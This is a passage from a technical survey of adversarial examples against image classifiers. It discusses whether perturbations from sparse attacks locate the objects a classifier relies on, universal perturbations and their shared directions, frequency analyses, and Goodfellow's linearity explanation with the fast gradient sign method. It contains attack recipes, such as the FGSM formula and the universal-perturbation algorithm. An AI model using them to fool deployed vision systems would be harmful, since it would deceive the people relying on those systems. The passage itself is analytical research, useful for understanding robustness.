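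This version of the score is partly circular. While the original label still scores highest, StrAttack works by reducing Z_t₀ − Z_t, and the gradient of that difference combines the same two derivatives that the saliency map multiplies. Suppose raising a pixel's value increases the target's score at a rate of 3 and decreases the original's at a rate of 2. The map gives that pixel 3 × 2 = 6, and the attack's gradient there has a size of 3 + 2 = 5. The attack therefore begins by pushing hardest on pixels that the map ranks highly, whatever the classifier has learned.

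For the five-pixel classifier, the adversarial saliency map marks only pixel 1, the only pixel that favours "sorrel" when it gets brighter. Against that mask, the ℓ∞ perturbation scores 0.45, the ℓ2 perturbation 0.89 and the sparsest perturbation 1. The classifier and the mask are the same in all three cases, so the score ranks attacks by how closely they keep to the most sensitive pixels. The sparsest perturbation gets a perfect score even though the pixel it changes contributed nothing to "goose" compared with black.

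Circularity may not fully explain the scores. In the GSE comparison, group-wise attacks scored higher than two attacks that limit only the number of pixels. One of those, Sparse-RS, searches without gradients, so its low score was expected. The other, PGD₀, uses gradients, so its lower score suggests that grouping has some effect of its own.

The map also ignores decreases in brightness, so it gives pixels 2 to 5 zero even though darkening them favours "sorrel" as well. Scores from different papers may not be comparable, because the formula that Sadiku and colleagues print keeps a pixel if either of the two conditions on the derivatives holds, whereas StrAttack's requires both.

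Class activation maps don't use pixel gradients, so the 0.77 is better evidence than the curves. Still, an attack on the label "goose" has to lower the goose score or raise another one, and the goose score is the sum of the goose map. An attack can often lower that sum with the smallest changes by targeting the regions where the map is largest. Some overlap between the perturbation and the map is therefore likely whether the vulnerability comes from linearity, data geometry or anything else.

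A more general worry about using saliency maps as a standard is that some may not depend on what the network has learned. In *Sanity checks for saliency maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced networks' trained weights with random ones and recomputed the maps. Some popular methods produced much the same picture, apparently because they were tracing edges in the image. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, a generalisation of the class activation map, passed the test. Elliott and colleagues ran the same check on their perturbations, randomising the network from its output backwards. The highlighted area spread from the object to other objects and textured regions and then mostly disappeared. They judged this by eye on three images, but it indicates that the location of a perturbation depends on what the network has learned.

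### Comparing perturbations with the objects in the picture

Because class activation maps sometimes fail, Imtiaz and colleagues compared perturbations with boxes people drew around objects in ImageNet images. Their localisation score divides the number of changed pixels inside the box by the number of pixels that are in the box, changed, or both. SAIF scored 0.126 in untargeted attacks on a ResNet50 and 0.118 in targeted ones. Three other sparse attacks scored between 0.001 and 0.006.

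The gap is large, but the measure is a poor one for sparse attacks. A perturbation can score high only by filling the box, and a sparse attack is designed to change few pixels. Suppose a box covers half of a 299 × 299 image, or about 44,700 pixels. An attack that changes 200 pixels, all inside the box, scores 0.0045, which is as low as the attacks compared with SAIF scored. An attack that changes 2,000 pixels inside the box still scores only 0.045.

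SAIF's figure of 0.126 is hard to reconcile with boxes of that size, and the paper gives the limit on changed values as 200 in one place and 2,000 in another. The share of changed pixels inside the box, reported alongside the share of the image that the box covers, would have been more informative.

Elliott and colleagues ran a better test of location on the first 2,000 ImageNet validation images. They squared the change at each pixel, averaged over the colours, blurred the result, and drew a rectangle around the largest connected region above a threshold. The rectangle counted as correct if its overlap with the human-drawn box was at least half of the area the two covered together. In a second test, the pointing game, a method must pick a single point on a named object. In the test's difficult subset, the object fills less than a quarter of the image and a distracting object is also present.

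| Method | Localisation error | Pointing game | Difficult subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the image | not reported | 69.6% | 42.4% |
| Ordinary perturbation | 0.46 | 81.2% | 62.9% |
| Perceptual-ball perturbation | 0.43 | 85.1% | 69.0% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.48 | 86.6% | 74.0% |

Multiplying the perceptual-ball map by the image gradient reduced the localisation error further, to 0.41.

Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so a method that always points at the centre is right 69.6% of the time. Most of the 85.1% is therefore weak evidence about the classifier. The difficult subset is a better test, because pointing at the centre is right only 42.4% of the time there. The perturbations are much more accurate than that, so they do carry information about where the object is.

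More surprisingly, the ordinary perturbations, which have no penalty on pixels, patches or inner layers, did nearly as well. Once blurred, they located objects slightly better than Grad-CAM. The perceptual term added only 0.03, and Elliott and colleagues chose which layers to penalise using the first 1,000 of the same 2,000 images. A structured attack may therefore be unnecessary for locating objects.

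Another limitation of human-drawn boxes is that they mark the object, not the classifier's evidence for it. Perceptual-ball perturbations sometimes highlighted the legs of the person behind a lawnmower, children near a tricycle, or people in front of a mountain. Elliott and colleagues list the last two as failed explanations. But a network might well use legs as evidence for a lawnmower, because the two often appear together in photographs. The perturbation would then mark features the classifier relies on, even though they lie outside the box.

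### Removing parts of the perturbation

An overlap between two maps is only a correlation. A more direct test is to remove something and see what happens to the scores. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, did this patch by patch. They took a successful adversarial example, restored the original pixels in one 13 × 13 patch, and recorded two numbers: how much the true label's score rose (d₀) and how much the target's score fell (d_t). The sum of the two is the patch's sensitivity score, and the ratio

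r = log₂(d_t / d₀)

describes its role. Above 1, the perturbation in that patch mainly promotes the target. Below −1, it mainly suppresses the true label. If restoring a patch raises the true label's score by 1 and lowers the target's by 4, then r = 2, so the patch mainly promotes the target.

The study covered 5,000 adversarial examples from four attacks on two ImageNet networks. Patches with stronger perturbations tended to have higher sensitivity scores, and the correlation was highest for StrAttack and lowest for an iterated version of the fast gradient sign method. The same two attacks had the highest and lowest interpretability scores, whether Xu and colleagues took the mask from class activation maps or either of two other saliency methods, GradCAM++ and RISE.

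This is less informative than it sounds. A sign-based attack changes nearly every value by a similar amount, so its patches vary little in strength, which leaves little to correlate with their effect. StrAttack concentrates its perturbation where the score responds most, so its strongest patches would be expected to have the largest effect. The test also restores the original pixels in a patch of the adversarial example rather than removing anything from the original photograph. It therefore shows that the wrong answer depends on certain parts of the perturbation, but not that the correct answer depended on the goose's head or the dog's face that was there before.

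The division into promotion and suppression is the more useful result. In one example, the attack made the network classify a Japanese spaniel as a bullfrog. The suppressing patches lay on the dog's face, while the promoting patches matched the region that the fooled network treated as the bullfrog's face. The promoting patches moved when the same photograph was given other targets, such as an acoustic guitar or a desktop computer. Imtiaz and colleagues report something similar for SAIF. The changes were concentrated on the original animal's face when the target was another animal, and usually fell on the body when the target was an inanimate object.

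The changed pixels therefore can't simply mark the features behind the original answer, because those features stay the same when the target changes. An experiment on a flatworm image that StrAttack caused to be classified as a knot supports this. Xu and colleagues confined the perturbation to the region that the class activation map marked as most important for "flatworm". The attack still worked, but the largest ℓ2 change to any patch rose from 0.25 to 1.2. This is only one image, chosen as an illustration, but it shows that the region that contributes most to the correct answer isn't always the easiest to attack.

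The location of the changed pixels is easiest to interpret when the photograph contains objects matching both the original and the adversarial label. In the StrAttack paper, Xu and colleagues attacked such photographs, including one of a pug and a street sign. Both StrAttack, which is sparse, and the dense attack weakened the class activation map over the pug and strengthened it over the sign. In these cases the changed regions seem to correspond to evidence for the two classes, and the dense attack shows this just as clearly as StrAttack.

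Xu and colleagues also examined the network's internal channels, which are closer to features than any map of pixels. They used a dataset in which people have outlined objects, parts, materials and colours, and measured how well each channel's active region matched an outlined concept. The 100 channels that responded most to adversarial perturbations generally matched human concepts better than 100 random channels from the same layer, and the link was stronger in deep layers. When an attack changed the network's classification from table lamp to couch, channels in the last layer that detect lamps became less active and those that detect sofas became more active. This shows which internal representations the attack disturbs, but the network couldn't classify the image as a couch without some change of this kind, so the result doesn't explain why a tiny change to the image could disturb them.

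### Removing parts of the image

To learn what the correct answer depended on, one has to alter the original image. Elliott and colleagues used a standard deletion test, which turns pixels grey in order of their rank on a saliency map and tracks the response for the original class. If the response collapses early, the map has found pixels that matter. The result is the area under the curve, so lower is better. The companion insertion test starts from a blurred image and restores the top-ranked pixels first, and there a larger area is better. Averaged over 5,000 images:

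| Map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perturbation, unblurred | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Perceptual-ball perturbation, unblurred | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Perceptual-ball perturbation, blurred | 0.12 | 0.63 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.11 | 0.64 |

The unblurred perceptual-ball map had the best deletion score of the methods compared, but it did worse than most at insertion, and blurring reversed this pattern. The deletion score is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that perturbations mark necessary pixels.

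A likely reason is that greying scattered, highly sensitive pixels is itself a kind of adversarial attack. In the five-pixel image, turning pixel 1 grey is the sparsest perturbation, and it changes the label. Under the deletion test, that change would count as proof that the pixel mattered. The insertion test instead requires a map of the pixels that build up evidence for a class, and a smooth map of the whole region works better for this. Before any blurring, the perturbation seems to be a good guide to which pixels the classifier is sensitive to, but only a mediocre guide to how much each pixel contributes to the classification.

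### Many perturbations for one image

Even if a perturbation marks pixels that matter, it is only one of many that would have worked. Heshmati and colleagues used five versions of ATOS to try to make the same vision transformer label a photograph of a chickadee "vacuum". The versions differed in the unit they counted and in whether they limited the strength of the changes. All five succeeded, and each changed a different set of pixels. If every set marked the features the network relies on, the network would be relying on five different sets of features at once.

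Such sets can be combined precisely using a duality between explanations and adversarial examples. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva show this duality in *On relating explanations and adversarial examples* (2019), which Sadiku and colleagues cite. A version for a single image needs two definitions. A set of pixels is an explanation if, as long as those pixels keep their values, no permitted change to the others can alter the label. A set of pixels is a flipping set if some permitted change to those pixels alone alters the label.

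Every explanation must share at least one pixel with every flipping set. Otherwise, an attacker could change the label without changing any of the explanation's pixels, which the definition of an explanation rules out. Conversely, any set that shares a pixel with every flipping set, called a hitting set, is an explanation. The minimal explanations are therefore the minimal hitting sets of the flipping sets, and the minimal flipping sets are the minimal hitting sets of the explanations.

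If pixels can take any value from 0 to 1, the five-pixel image has two minimal flipping sets. One is pixel 1 alone, and the other is pixels 2 to 5 together, since blackening all four brings the score down to 0. An explanation must include at least one pixel from each set, so the minimal explanations are {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {1, 4} and {1, 5}. For example, fixing the pixels in {1, 2} at their values of 0 and 0.5 keeps the score from falling below 0.5, whatever values the other pixels take.

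This gives the argument from location some support, because the sparse attack found pixel 1, which belongs to every explanation. In general, if changing a single pixel can alter the label, that pixel is part of every explanation under the same rules.

This support weakens quickly as the flipping set gets larger. StrAttack typically changes tens of thousands of values in an ImageNet image, and the duality implies only that every explanation includes at least one of them. Finding a full explanation would require knowing every minimal flipping set. An attack finds one flipping set at a time, usually without a guarantee that it is minimal, and the number of possible sets grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Ignatiev and colleagues demonstrated the duality on small images such as MNIST digits.

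The explanations also depend on which changes are permitted, even when the classifier stays the same. Suppose no pixel in the five-pixel image may change by more than 0.3. Raising pixel 1 then lowers the score by at most 1.2, and darkening each of the others lowers it by at most 0.3. Lowering the score to 0 now requires changing pixel 1 and any three of the others, so the minimal explanations are pixel 1 alone or any two of pixels 2 to 5. The explanation {2, 3}, for example, leaves out pixel 1. If the limit is 0.2, no permitted perturbation lowers the score to 0, so the empty set counts as an explanation.

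### From reliance to vulnerability

Two classifiers can rely on the same pixels and still differ in robustness. In the five-pixel example, adding a constant of 2 to the classifier's score raises the image's score from 2 to 4. The weights don't change, so the sensitivity map stays the same and the sparsest attack still changes only pixel 1. But that attack now has to raise pixel 1 by 1 instead of 0.5, and the smallest ℓ∞ perturbation grows from 0.25 to 0.5, so the second classifier is twice as robust on this image.

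One could test the link between a classifier's reliance on features and its vulnerability by intervening on those features. Xu and colleagues began to do this by switching off channels that responded strongly to perturbations and detected concepts related to the attack's target class. In preliminary results, the network became more robust and slightly less accurate on ordinary images. This supports the idea that attacks work through those channels. It is weaker evidence about the origin of the vulnerability, because switching off channels that an attack uses can improve robustness regardless of why they were easy to exploit.

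The perceptual-ball experiments separate the two questions more clearly. Elliott and colleagues designed their penalty to counter what they call exploding gradients, in which each layer of a deep network can amplify a small change from the layer before. When they restricted this amplification, the perturbations grew larger and concentrated on the object, as expected if they marked the relevant features, but remained invisible to the human eye. Elliott and colleagues conclude that amplification through the layers partly explains why small changes fool the classifier, and that the rest of the effect comes from slight changes to many pixels adding up.

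## What perturbation patterns contain

A map of changed pixels does not show which values rise, which fall, or whether the changes together form anything recognisable. Some patterns fool the classifier on most photographs, so we can learn more from them about the classifier in general than from noise that works on only one photograph.

### One pattern for most images

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, built a single pattern v that changes a network's label for most of the images it is added to. The algorithm starts with a blank pattern and goes through a set of training images:

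1. If adding v already changes the label of the current image, v stays as it is.
2. Otherwise, an ordinary ℓ2 attack finds the smallest extra change that takes the image plus v across the decision boundary.
3. The algorithm adds this change to v and pulls the result back inside the perturbation budget.
4. It keeps making passes through the set until v changes the labels of a large enough share of the images.

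Patterns computed from 10,000 training images, with an ℓ∞ limit of 10 on the 0–255 brightness scale, changed between 77.8% and 93.7% of the labels that each of six ImageNet networks gave to 50,000 new images. A pattern computed from only 500 training images, half the number of classes, changed GoogLeNet's labels for more than 30% of new images.

The patterns also transfer between networks. One computed on VGG-19 fooled each of the other five networks on at least 53% of images, and one computed on ResNet-152 fooled the other five on 45.5% to 50.5%. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* that computing a pattern on a single fixed set of model weights makes it weaker than it could be. They instead vary the model and the data together while computing the pattern.

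A network has many universal perturbations. Shuffling the training images gave five perturbations for GoogLeNet that looked alike but were nearly perpendicular, with a normalised dot product of at most 0.1 between any two. Training VGG-F further on images containing ten such perturbations lowered the success rate of a newly computed perturbation from 93.7% to 76.2%. After a second round of training, the rate was 80.0%.

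Although the algorithm does not target a particular wrong label, the network assigns most perturbed images one of a few dominant labels. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) offers a partial explanation of how a pattern can override the photograph. It measured how uncertain a network's classification was at successive layers and found that universal perturbations made it much more certain at early layers. The paper interprets this to mean that the pattern supplies the dominant features and the photograph acts as noise.

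### Shared directions at the decision boundary

Universal perturbations are surprisingly small given the √d rule. If the boundaries near different photographs faced in unrelated directions, a pattern aimed at one photograph would affect the others about as much as random noise does. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues calculated that such a pattern would need an ℓ2 size of about 20,000 to fool the classifier, but their universal perturbations needed only 2,000. A typical photograph measures 50,000 on the same scale.

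To look for shared directions, they computed the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's label for each of many images, which is perpendicular to the decision boundary where it crosses. They scaled these perturbations to the same length and used a singular value decomposition to find the directions that account for most of the set. A few directions accounted for far more than they would in a set of random vectors. A random combination of the top 100 directions, with a size of 2,000, fooled CaffeNet on 38% of new images, compared with 10% for random noise of the same size.

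A rough calculation shows why the subspace helps so much. Dividing the figure of 20,000 by √d, which is about 390, puts a typical photograph about 50 units from the boundary. Random noise of size 2,000 moves the photograph only about 2,000/390, or 5 units, along the shortest route to the boundary. If that route lay entirely within the 100 shared directions, a random vector of the same size among them would typically move the photograph 2,000/√100, or 200 units, towards the boundary or away from it, and would move it at least 50 units towards the boundary about 40% of the time. This estimate assumes a flat boundary and a single rival class, so its closeness to 38% is partly luck.

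The shared directions explain why one pattern can fool a network on many images, but like the √d rule, they don't explain why the decision boundary is so close to the images.

### Whether the network classifies by the same directions

In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) tested whether networks are vulnerable in directions they don't use to classify ordinary images. They measured how sharply the boundary around each class curves in different directions, averaged over many images. Moving an image along the most curved directions changed its class score in much the same way whatever the image showed. On CIFAR-10, for example, adding a faint diamond pattern made a network classify deer and other objects as frogs. This also accounts for the dominant labels, since particular directions push images towards particular classes.

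Jetley and colleagues then kept only the images' components along chosen directions. A fairly small number of highly curved directions often preserved most of the accuracy, while the flattest directions contributed little. The subspaces most useful for classification also contained the largest share of the adversarial perturbations. Attacks confined to a subspace that held little of the object's recognisable appearance needed much larger perturbations.

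For a linear classifier, this overlap is inevitable. The score w·x depends only on the component of the image along w, so the classifier and the attacker have to use the same direction. A deep network could, for example, have been vulnerable mainly in directions where it had overfitted the training images. But accuracy along the most curved directions was nearly identical on training and test images, which counts against overfitting as the cause.

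The result also predicts that discarding the vulnerable directions will reduce accuracy without making the network safe. Jetley and colleagues shrank ImageNet photographs to 120 pixels on each side and enlarged them again before passing them to AlexNet. Accuracy fell from 57.75% to 51.75%, and perturbations computed without the resizing fooled the network on 36% of images instead of all of them. Making the same perturbations ten times as large raised the fooling rate to 93%, although their magnitude was still less than 2% of that of the photographs.

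Knowing which directions or pixels a network uses doesn't explain why such small changes are enough to change its prediction. Jetley and colleagues attribute the problem to how the network responds to the features rather than to the features themselves. Training can also change which directions matter. Modas (2022), in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, found that deep networks tend to ignore features that don't help separate the classes, and that adversarial training exploits this tendency to make the networks robust.

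### Whether perturbations are high-frequency noise

Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Waves with low spatial frequency complete few cycles across the image and form its broad shading, while high-frequency waves form its fine detail. Photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies. A common claim is that adversarial perturbations are high-frequency noise, which people barely see and which blurring or JPEG compression should remove.

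*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) reports that ImageNet networks trained on only the high frequencies of photographs reached over 50% accuracy, using detail that is almost invisible to people. High frequencies therefore contain information about the label. But adversarial perturbations against a standard network had their energy spread roughly evenly over all frequencies, which makes them high-frequency compared with a photograph but not compared with random noise. The standard network was also sensitive to added waves of nearly every frequency, so an attacker who couldn't use high frequencies could use others.

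Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, traced much of the disagreement to the choice of dataset. Standard models trained on CIFAR-10 were most sensitive to high frequencies in the perturbation, while those trained on ImageNet and on a smaller version of it were most sensitive to low and middle frequencies. Classification also depended more on low frequencies for ImageNet than for CIFAR-10. Randomly removing 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies during training reduced accuracy by about 2% on CIFAR-10 and 35% on ImageNet.

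Maiya and colleagues attributed the pattern to the dataset alone, but later work shows that the model also affects it. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) found that perturbations shifted towards low frequencies when the model relied more on them. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, compared architectures on the same datasets by blurring adversarial examples to different degrees. Middle and high frequencies accounted for most of the attacks' effect on convolutional networks, while low and middle frequencies accounted for most of their effect on vision transformers.

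Blurring raised the accuracy of standard convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 adversarial examples from zero to a peak of about 40%. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that filtering can make the networks less vulnerable. But the attacks were computed without the filter, so the test has the same weakness as the one in which resizing appeared to help AlexNet.

The attack method also affects the spectrum. Perturbations that *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) produces through the decoder of a generative image model contain relatively less middle- and high-frequency energy than those from attacks that change pixels directly. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) attacked vision-language models, which take both images and text, using projected gradient descent restricted to either low or high frequencies. Both versions were highly effective at a budget of 8/255. The high-frequency claim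 therefore describes some standard models trained on small images, but is wrong as a general account.

The spectrum of a network's perturbations may not be the cause of its robustness, even when the two are closely correlated. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) studied networks trained to make their internal activity resemble recordings from human visual areas. Networks matched to later visual areas were more robust, and their perturbations had more energy between 28 and 56 cycles per image, a band that people depend on to recognise objects. Across the models, the rank correlation between robustness and the share of energy in this band was 0.98.

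Shao and colleagues then trained other networks on images with the information outside the band scrambled. These networks also learned to rely on the band, but they were no more robust, and some were less so. Training that favoured low frequencies improved robustness modestly, even though it shifted the frequencies the networks relied on much further than the brain recordings had. The cause of robustness therefore could not be identified from its near-perfect correlation with perturbation structure.

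### Recognisable shapes

Perturbations of standard networks usually look like noise, perhaps because each network adds its own noise to a shape that many networks share. Menn, Feng and Lee (2022), in *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations*, tried to recover this shape. For each of 200 photographs from 20 classes, they made ten slightly noisy copies, attacked every copy on each of 270 ImageNet networks, and averaged the 2,700 resulting perturbations.

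In untargeted attacks, the average looked like a negative of the original object. Adding it to a photograph of a shark, for example, subtracts a faint shark, an effect Menn and colleagues call masking. They inverted the averages, increased their contrast and asked twelve people to choose among the 20 labels. The participants named the original class 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. The 80.7% excludes the highest and lowest scores for each group of images.

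The averages also transferred much better than perturbations from a single network, ResNet-50:

| Measure | ResNet-50 alone | Average over 270 networks |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 names the object from the perturbation alone | 5.5% | 56.0% |
| Accuracy of ResNet-50 under attack | 0% | 13.0% |
| Mean accuracy of three other networks under attack | 63.3% | 13.2% |

An attack can succeed without a shape that another network can recognise. In the second row of the table, ResNet-50's own perturbations fooled it every time, although VGG-16 could identify almost nothing in them. This is evidence against Menn and colleagues' conclusion that recognisable content is what fools networks. The shapes offer a plausible explanation of transfer, because averaging keeps what the perturbations have in common. But attacking many networks at once could improve transfer even if the resulting perturbations had no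 recognisable shape.

People also recognised the correct class rather than the wrong one. There is less evidence that perturbations add features of the target class, which Menn and colleagues call generation. In one targeted attack meant to turn a Siamese cat into a tiger, the averaged perturbation added orange fur and stronger stripes. Menn and colleagues found it hard to get comparable results for dissimilar classes, such as a cat and a car, perhaps because different networks add different features that cancel out when averaged.

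### What people see in adversarial images

Psychologists have tested whether people can pick up the same content without averaging. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019), Zhenglong Zhou and Chaz Firestone showed people images that had fooled a network and asked them to guess which of two labels the network had assigned. In the first experiment, participants picked the network's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But those images were synthetic patterns, some with obvious visual similarities to the labeled object, rather than photographs with faint perturbations.

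In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020), Marin Dujmović, Gaurav Malhotra and Jeffrey Bowers reanalysed the data and ran five new experiments. They found much weaker agreement, which depended on the images and the alternative labels offered. Some ways of generating the images produced no agreement.

Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues came closer to the ordinary case in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023). They showed people pairs of perturbed photographs and asked, for instance, which looked more like a cat, though neither photograph contained one. People chose the image perturbed towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 steps out of 255. So some perturbations contain a trace of the target class that affects human vision too. But a forced choice can reveal a very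 slight bias, and the participants would not have called either photograph a cat. This makes the size of the network's response harder to explain, because people and the network both respond to the pattern but only the network's classification changes.

### Perturbations of adversarially trained models

The target class is often much easier to see in perturbations computed against adversarially trained models. Heshmati and colleagues used ATOS to attack two of the most robust ImageNet models, and the changed regions took on features of the target class. When the target was "snail", attacks on the two models made different snail-like changes to the same photograph.

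These images illustrate the effect but are weak evidence of how common it is. They come from two randomly chosen photographs, and nobody rated the resemblance. Heshmati and colleagues also relaxed the limits on the perturbations so that the attacks would succeed. This made the changes plainly visible, and visible changes can more easily depict something. The effect also depended on the attack. On the same models, StrAttack's changes were not always meaningful, and those of another group-sparse attack, FWnucl, looked like noise.

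One reason for the resemblance is that adversarial training removes noise from the gradient. Menn and colleagues sketch this argument with two equally important pixels. Suppose that both get brighter together whenever a snail's shell is present. Three different gradients would then respond equally to the shell, but would give an attacker different opportunities:

| Gradient | Gain when both pixels brighten by 0.1 | Largest gain, ℓ2 budget 0.1 | Largest gain, ℓ∞ budget 0.1 |
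|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −1) | 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.4 |
| (2, 0) | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.2 |
| (1, 1) | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.2 |

Adversarial training penalises the gains in the last two columns, so it discourages the first gradient, whose opposite signs look like noise and help only the attacker. Under an ℓ2 budget it also favours spreading the response evenly over the shell, as Menn and colleagues argue. Under an ℓ∞ budget, which is common in adversarial training, the last two gradients are equally good, so this argument doesn't explain why the shape fills in.

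Yin and colleagues suggest another reason why perturbations of adversarially trained models can look meaningful. The perturbations of their model had most of their energy at low frequencies, as natural images do. Researchers who generate pictures of what a network responds to often restrict the search to low frequencies because the results look more meaningful.

Both explanations concern the sensitivities that remain after adversarial training has removed others. A snail-like perturbation may show what a robust model uses to recognise snails, but a standard model also has the sensitivities that adversarial training removes, and a much smaller perturbation can exploit them.

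## The explanation from linear behaviour

In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise because deep networks are too linear. The explanation in early discussions had been that the networks are extremely non-linear.

### How small changes add up

Suppose a classifier's score for an image x is w·x, the sum of each pixel value multiplied by its weight. Adding a perturbation η to the image changes the score by w·η. Under an ℓ∞ constraint, which limits the change in each pixel to at most ε, the perturbation that increases the score most is η = ε·sign(w). It raises the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights.

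For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, weights that are all 0.01 in size, and a budget of 8/255, each change contributes only about 0.0003 to the score, but together they contribute 0.96. If the attacker picked the direction of each change at random, most of the contributions would cancel and the score would typically shift by about 0.017. The aligned perturbation shifts the score 55 times as much, which is the √d factor again.

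Goodfellow and colleagues called this "accidental steganography", because the classifier responds to a faint signal that matches its weights even when other signals in the image are much stronger.

Deep networks are nonlinear, but engineers build them from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. The most common is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive inputs unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved a handwritten 4 steadily along the attack direction, the network's class scores changed in nearly straight segments, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of step sizes. This fits the finding that adversarial examples occupy whole regions rather than isolated points.

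### The fast gradient sign method

If the loss L is close to linear around an image, then L(x + η) ≈ L(x) + ∇ₓL·η, and the gradient plays the part of the weights. The best perturbation under an ℓ∞ budget is therefore

η = ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

This is the fast gradient sign method. For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, it finds the most damaging perturbation exactly. For a deep network it works well only if the gradient at the image remains a fair guide across the budget, so Goodfellow and colleagues took its success as evidence of linearity. These were their results in 2014:

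| Classifier | Dataset | ε | Error under attack | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 3s against 7s | MNIST | 0.25 | 99% | not reported |
| Softmax classifier (one linear layer) | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Radial basis function network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

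Each unit in a maxout network outputs the largest of several weighted sums. A perturbation budget of 0.25 is eight times the usual budget for CIFAR-10 today, but people can still read the digits, whose pixels are nearly all black or white. The CIFAR-10 budget applies to images rescaled to a standard deviation of about 0.5.

A radial basis function network responds only to inputs close to a stored template, so it is far from linear. Its confidence averaged 60.6% on ordinary images but was low on the perturbed digits it mislabelled, and Goodfellow and colleagues counted this as support for their account. Even so, the network mislabelled more than half of the perturbed digits.

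They also proposed that adversarial examples transfer because every network trained on a task resembles the linear classifier that one would fit to the same data. An attack direction that works on one network should then work on the others. They gave the maxout network's adversarial examples to the softmax classifier and the radial basis function network. When the softmax classifier and the maxout network were both wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the radial basis function network and the maxout network. Linearity therefore seems to account for some of the agreement, but the radial basis function network, which is very non-linear, also agreed more than half the time.

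Averaging the outputs of twelve maxout networks gave little protection against adversarial examples. The error was 91.1% when the attack targeted the whole group and 87.9% when it targeted a single member. This is evidence against the idea that the failures come from quirks of individual networks.

### Three claims in one

The linear explanation combines three claims, any of which could be true without the others:

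- **Local linearity:** the class scores change almost linearly within the perturbation budget.
- **Steep slope:** the scores change quickly compared with the margin, the gap between the correct class's score and the best rival's.
- **Linearity as the cause:** the network is vulnerable because it is linear, so a less linear network would be more robust.

Suppose the linear classifier above has a margin of 0.5 on some image. The aligned perturbation shifts the score by 0.96, so it changes the label. If we divide every weight by ten and add a constant that restores the margin to 0.5, the classifier is still linear, but the same perturbation shifts the score by only 0.096 and no longer changes the label. A nonlinear classifier can also be vulnerable, if its score is flat at the image but drops sharply a short distance away.

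Robustness depends on how steep the slope is relative to the margin. Multiplying all the scores by ten makes every slope ten times as steep but doesn't move the decision boundary. Adding a constant to the five-pixel classifier's score doubled its robustness without changing its slope.

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, give a bound that separates slope from non-linearity:

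|L(x + δ) − L(x)| ≤ |δ·∇ₓL(x)| + γ

Here γ is the largest error of the linear approximation within the budget. An attack can raise the loss through the slope, the departure from linearity, or both.

### Objections from linear classifiers

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected to the dimension argument on the grounds that adding pixels does not increase the perturbation's effect, w·η, relative to the score it has to overcome, w·x. If the weights and pixel values keep the same statistics, both terms grow in proportion to the number of pixels.

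They tested this on handwritten 3s and 7s with a linear support vector machine, which maximises the margin between the two classes. They trained one classifier on 28 × 28 images and another on the same images enlarged to 200 × 200, and both had an error rate of 2.7%. To get 99% of the test digits misclassified, perturbations needed an ℓ2 norm of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. Both amount to a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel, so the classifier was no easier to fool with 51 times as many pixels.

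Tanay and Griffin also constructed a linear classification problem without adversarial examples. The left half of each 100 × 100 image is random noise, and the right half is all black in one class and all white in the other. The support vector machine learns to ignore the noise and give roughly equal weight to every pixel on the right. An attacker has to turn the whole right half grey to reach the decision boundary, and a person would also see that image as halfway between the two classes. So a linear classifier with 10,000 input dimensions doesn't necessarily have adversarial examples, contrary to the claim by Goodfellow and colleagues that linearity in high dimensions is sufficient to produce them.

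Perturbations of linear and deep classifiers also look different. On the digits, the linear classifier's perturbation is visible and resembles the average 3 minus the average 7, whereas GoogLeNet's perturbations on ImageNet are invisible in the images and resemble fine noise. Tanay and Griffin concluded that the linear account does not explain why the boundary lies so close to the data, and they offered a geometric explanation.

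### How the slope grows with image size

The dimension argument seems more plausible once it accounts for the initial size of a network's weights. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, noted that standard random starting weights shrink in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of inputs to a unit. The effect of an ℓ∞ perturbation should therefore grow with √d rather than d. In the example above, going from 32 × 32 to 224 × 224 pixels multiplies the number of values by 49. With the weights fixed at 0.01, the aligned shift would rise from 0.96 to 47, but with weights that shrink by a factor of 7, it would rise only to 6.7.

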